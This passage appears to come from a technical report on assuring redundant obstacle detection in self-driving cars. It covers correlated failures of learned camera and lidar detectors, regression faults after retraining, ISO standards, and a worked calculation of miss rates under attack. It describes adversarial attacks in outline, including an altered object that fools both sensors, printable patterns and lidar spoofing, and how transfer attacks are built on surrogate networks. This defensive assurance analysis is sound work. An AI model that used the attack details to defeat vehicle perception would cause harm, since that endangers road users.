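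Diversity between learned channels can then serve to make emergency interventions rarer rather than to guarantee safety. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with a nuclear plant, where a limitation system intervenes early to make emergency shutdowns rarer and a shutdown system guarantees safety. In a car, two diverse learned detectors could likewise make emergency braking rare while a conventional backup guarantees safety. If the engineers overestimate the diversity, passengers experience more hard stops than expected, but the safety claim doesn't depend on the diversity.

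### Current standards

Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, has one clause on analysing dependent failures, another on dividing a safety requirement between elements, and an annex on finding dependent failures. The 2018 edition is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. The 2026 edition exists only in draft. Comments on a working draft of the new Part 9 closed in March 2026, and ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the new Part 8 on 14 October.

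ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes their nominal performance. A detector that misreads a tampered sign may have no fault in this sense, because every part works as designed. An analysis limited to malfunctions could therefore find nothing wrong with two detectors that are fooled by the same image.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) comes closer to the problem because it covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs. Its draft scope included architectural measures against failures and evidence for an assurance argument. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its control measures. A newer series with the same title is in preparation, and voting on a committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional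 safety and AI systems* (2026), closed in April. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include general considerations on how security threats affect the safety of AI systems.

### Faults that retraining introduces

An engineer may measure how often two channels fail together and find the rate acceptable, but retraining either channel can invalidate that measurement, even if the retrained channel becomes more accurate.

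Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to label communication sessions as clean or as attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right. They call these regression faults, after the software term for a repair that breaks something else.

The 784 newly misclassified sessions are less than 0.5% of the test set, but they make up nearly half of the errors after retraining. At these accuracies, the network made about 3,900 errors before retraining and about 1,700 afterward.

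For a redundant system, it matters whether a retrained component's errors overlap with the other component's. Suppose a camera detector misses 1,000 obstacles in a million, and the lidar detector also misses 50 of those 1,000. Retraining cuts the camera detector's misses to 500, but the lidar detector also misses 100 of these. The number of obstacles that both detectors miss has doubled, even though the camera detector has improved.

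Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility for a camera and a lidar. They did not study it, but they say their observations do not rule it out, and they did find regression faults in ensembles of learned models. An engineer can check for the problem by keeping a set of obstacles that only one channel detects and rerunning it after every retraining. Attack success rates measured before retraining apply to the old model, so the engineer would have to repeat those tests too.

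### Six candidate premises

The table ranks six premises by how much they claim, starting with the boldest. The later ones claim less but are easier to support.

| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channels fail independently | None that covers attacks, and most experiments on accidental failures contradict it | More joint failures than the separate rates imply, or a way to craft inputs that fool both | Every demand |
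| No input within a stated budget defeats the system | A certificate | A change outside the budget, or a combination rule that breaks the proof | Certified images, against any attacker who stays within the budget |
| The correlation is below a stated bound on ordinary demands | Counts of joint failures in representative tests | More joint failures in service, retraining or new driving conditions | Accidental failures |
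| Joint attacks of a stated strength failed | Records of the attacks | A stronger attack, a better surrogate or a leaked model | The attacks that the testers tried |
| An attacker must act on two physical channels at once | Separate sensors, each with a complete detector | One object that misleads both sensors | Attacks that reach only one sensor |
| One channel is not learned | Design documents and conventional verification | A learned component earlier in that channel, or false sensor data | The hazards that the channel covers |

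#### Independent failures

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving...* that directly proving better-than-human perception on German roads would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two independent detectors would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion.

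In pairs of small networks trained on handwritten letters or on CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation between the two networks' errors was always between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.58 on the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.66 on the photographs. Giving each network a different view of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered it further, but not enough to achieve the savings in testing that independence would allow.

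If two detectors each miss a share *p* of demands and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is about ρ*p* + *p*². With *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.57, that is 571 in a million, so adding the second detector would cut the miss rate by less than half. The test networks got between 9% and 34% of images wrong, so their exact correlations may not apply to a good obstacle detector. But those correlations are a reason to measure the detectors' correlation rather than assume it is small.

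#### Bounded correlation

Showing that the correlation between components' failures is below some bound can take far less data than showing that the failures are independent. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence in a claim and finds no shared misses in the test.

- To show directly that the pair misses at most one obstacle in a million, the test needs about 3 million obstacles.
- To show that the second detector misses at most 0.1% of the obstacles that the first misses, as independence implies, it needs about 3,000 misses by the first detector. At one miss per thousand, collecting them also takes about 3 million obstacles.
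- To show that the second detector misses at most 5% of them, it needs 59 misses by the first, or about 59,000 obstacles. If the test finds one shared miss, it needs 93.

Gottschalk and colleagues, using a different argument, also conclude that in the second case, proving a correlation low enough to be useful takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The 5% bound is achievable, but it supports a joint miss rate no lower than 50 in a million, and it applies only where the test obstacles are representative of those on the road.

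#### Certificates and failed attacks

A certificate holds for an original image and every permitted alteration of it, but a vehicle under attack receives only the altered image. Engineers can therefore use certificates mainly to estimate the share of scenes that are protected. If the system is certified on 85% of representative images, an attacker limited to permitted alterations cannot succeed on about 85% of ordinary scenes, but can still choose from the other 15%.

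Failed attacks support a weaker claim, whose value depends on how hard the testers tried. The assurance case should state the budget, what the attacker knew, which surrogates the testers used, how long each search ran, and whether they optimised one input against all the channels and the rule that combines them. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose designers had also reported failed attacks, so the case should name who must repeat the tests when better attack methods appear.

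#### Two physical channels

The fifth premise concerns the effort an attack requires, not its probability. Werling and colleagues note that using sensors with different operating principles can often minimise the shared influences on performance but cannot entirely eliminate them. The dented cone, for example, misled both sensors with a single change of shape.

The narrower premise that no flat printed pattern can hide an obstacle is easier to defend, because such a pattern barely changes the shape that the lidar measures. The premise holds only if the lidar has a complete detector of its own and the vehicle brakes when that detector alone reports an obstacle.

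### Testing the claim that one channel is not learned

A fixed rule can brake the vehicle whenever enough lidar points lie in the vehicle's path and within its stopping distance. The rule has no trained parameters, so an attacker cannot prepare an adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the rule.

The dented cone of Cao and colleagues fooled the lidar networks because its laser points no longer looked like an obstacle to them, but a solid cone still returns points. A rule that only counts points would probably have triggered braking, although Cao and colleagues did not test one. To evade such a rule, an object would have to return very few pulses, or the attacker would have to suppress the real ones.

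Causing false braking would be easier, because a rule that brakes for a small cluster of lidar points would also brake for spoofed ones. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the rule would then be more likely to miss small or distant obstacles.

A channel without learning can also fail by accident. In the TIGARS golf cart, the lidar was part of a safety monitor that covered the camera's blind spot and could override the other controls. Laboratory tests revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. The lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance poorly. Even after the engineers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, the cart stopped later than it should have according to the lidar data.

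Some fixed rules rely on learned components for their inputs. The rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calculate safe distances from other road users without any learning, but they require those road users' positions. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if the perception system misses a pedestrian, a checker that uses the same model of the surroundings will miss the pedestrian too. The independence premise must therefore cover the whole path from the sensor to the brakes.

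Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the limits of a simple braking guard. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and an American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They cite tests in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Some of these systems use machine learning themselves. A sensitive guard also forces the main system to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it.

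Even so, a simple rule can avoid failures that more sophisticated systems introduce. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and the changing labels kept it from predicting where she was heading. A rule to brake for any solid object would not have depended on the label, though it could have acted only once she was in the car's path.

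If the vehicle brakes when any channel detects an obstacle, it cannot miss obstacles more often than its best channel does, however strongly the failures are correlated. If a lidar backup misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the attacker cannot interfere with the lidar, the vehicle misses at most one in 10,000, even if the attacker has defeated every camera network. The attacker might still choose a moment when the lidar performs worst, such as during heavy rain, so the engineer should use the backup's miss rate in the worst permitted conditions, not its average.

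### One case worked through

The car in the diversity argument has two learned detectors and no backup. Each detector misses one in a thousand ordinary obstacles, so if their misses were independent, both would miss one in a million.

Safety engineers can allow for shared failures with a common-cause share, or beta factor, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, for example, adjust 31 failure models to a common beta factor for pairs of components. With an assumed share of 5%, the calculation is

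0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 50 missed obstacles in a million. The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that the remaining failures coincide. The common-cause share alone makes the joint miss rate about fifty times as high as independence implies.

A share of 5% may be far too low for learned detectors, since Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations more than ten times as high. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same method to three language-model agents and a majority vote, and varies the share to test how much the result depends on it. The calculation also includes failures of the voting rule, which adding agents cannot reduce.

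Now suppose an attack fools the first detector 95% of the time, and 20% of the successful attacks also fool the second. Both detectors then miss the obstacle in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of attacks. The 20% is an assumption, since the share of attacks that transferred in the experiments ranged from almost nothing to about 90%.

If a share *a* of all obstacles involves an attack, the overall miss rate is

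(1 − *a*) × 0.000051 + *a* × 0.19

The table gives this rate for several values of *a*. The last column uses 91% instead of 19%, the lowest of the rates at which Cao and colleagues' three altered objects fooled both the camera and the lidar network.

| Share of obstacles with an attack | Misses per million, 19% joint success | Misses per million, 91% joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 |
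| 1 in a million | 51 | 52 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 142 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 241 | 961 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,950 | 9,150 |

With 19% joint success, attacks cause as many misses as accidental failures do when they affect about one obstacle in 3,700. If the detectors failed independently on ordinary obstacles, one attack per 190,000 obstacles would double the overall rate. The result can vary by a factor of almost 40 depending on *a*, even though every row has the same detectors and attack.

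Testing cannot provide a value for *a*. A test fleet mostly drives where nobody is attacking it. If it meets a million obstacles without an attack, that supports an attack rate below about three per million obstacles, but only for that fleet and period. The rate can rise within days if someone then publishes a printable adversarial pattern, and the number of attackers may grow with the number of vehicles on the road.

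The average also doesn't show whether the misses would occur together. Suppose 1,000 cars with the same software pass one altered object. The expected number of misses is 190, but because the cars share the same networks, the object will probably fool nearly all of them or almost none. This is closer to a 19% chance of 1,000 misses than to 190 misses every time.

An engineer can still estimate the probability of an attack, *a*, as a judgement, much as Littlewood and Strigini treat it as a strength of belief. The assurance case should report this judgement separately from two measured or bounded results, the miss rate without an attack and the miss rate given an attack. A reader who disagrees with the judgement can then replace it without redoing the tests.

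### Choosing test surrogates by similarity

The 20% in this case would have to come from attacks prepared on surrogates, and the engineer has to decide which surrogates to use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) argues that testing every surrogate is infeasible and proposes choosing a few by their similarity to the target.

Cox and Bunzel measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs the same images through two networks, records their internal signals and compares which images each network treats as alike. The score runs from 0 to 1. They recommend more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one that scores high against the target and one that scores low. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high and 0.35 for low, and would then use regression to estimate the risk from the results.

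The proposal has a sensible aim, because similar surrogates may repeat the same test and miss weaknesses that more varied ones might find. The thresholds would also give an assurance case a simple way to record how varied the test attacks were. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that their method finds more successful attacks than choosing the same number of surrogates at random.

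There is also reason for doubt, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 in the earlier work that Cox and Bunzel cite. Their thresholds would therefore select only from the two ends of a narrow range. Cox and Bunzel say engineers should adjust the thresholds by experiment.

A low score also does not show that two networks have different weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues proved that networks can give identical outputs while their internal signals differ. Rotating one network's signals does not change the CKA score, but stretching some signals more than others does. Two networks could therefore have a low score even if every adversarial image that fools one also fools the other.

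Five surrogates may also be too few, because a regression fitted to a small number of them estimates typical risk, while an attacker looks for the best surrogate. Among the deepfake detectors, an average attack rarely transferred, but the best of 118 versions of each image succeeded 96% of the time.

The method would need another step for a redundant system, because Cox and Bunzel consider one target at a time. The testers would choose surrogates for each channel and optimise a single input against all of them. They could check the method by building a large pool of surrogates, choosing five by similarity and five at random, and comparing each group's best joint attack with the best from the whole pool.

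### The argument rewritten

The version of the diversity argument below supplements the two learned detectors with a backup that has its own lidar and a fixed braking rule. The car brakes if any of the three channels detects an obstacle. The percentages come from the worked case, and a real assurance case would need measured values. The argument gives no overall failure rate under attack, because that would require knowing how often attacks occur. It also does not cover false braking, which an attacker can cause by fooling any one channel.

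| Claim | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| 1. In the stated driving conditions, each learned detector misses at most one ordinary obstacle in 1,000. | Test obstacles that do not represent the road, or a change to the model or sensor |
| 2. The second detector misses at most 5% of the ordinary obstacles that the first misses, so the pair misses at most 50 in a million. | More shared misses in tests or in service, or retraining of either detector |
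| 3. Attackers who use the listed methods, surrogates and budgets hide an obstacle from both learned detectors in at most 19% of attempts. | A stronger attack, access to both networks, or an object that misleads both sensors more often |
| 4. The backup shares no sensor with the learned detectors, and its path from sensor to brakes contains no learned component. | A shared part, or a learned filter in the backup's software |
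| 5. Below a stated speed, the backup stops the car for any obstacle above a stated size that is directly ahead. | A blind spot, bad weather, a surface that returns too few laser pulses, or interference with the lidar |
| 6. Within the limits of claim 5, an attacker who hides an obstacle from the car must defeat the backup's lidar as well as both learned detectors. | Failure of claim 4 or 5, or one object that defeats all three channels cheaply |
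| 7. Outside those limits, the car relies on the two learned detectors, and claim 3 is the only protection claimed against an attack. | Anything that overturns claim 3 |
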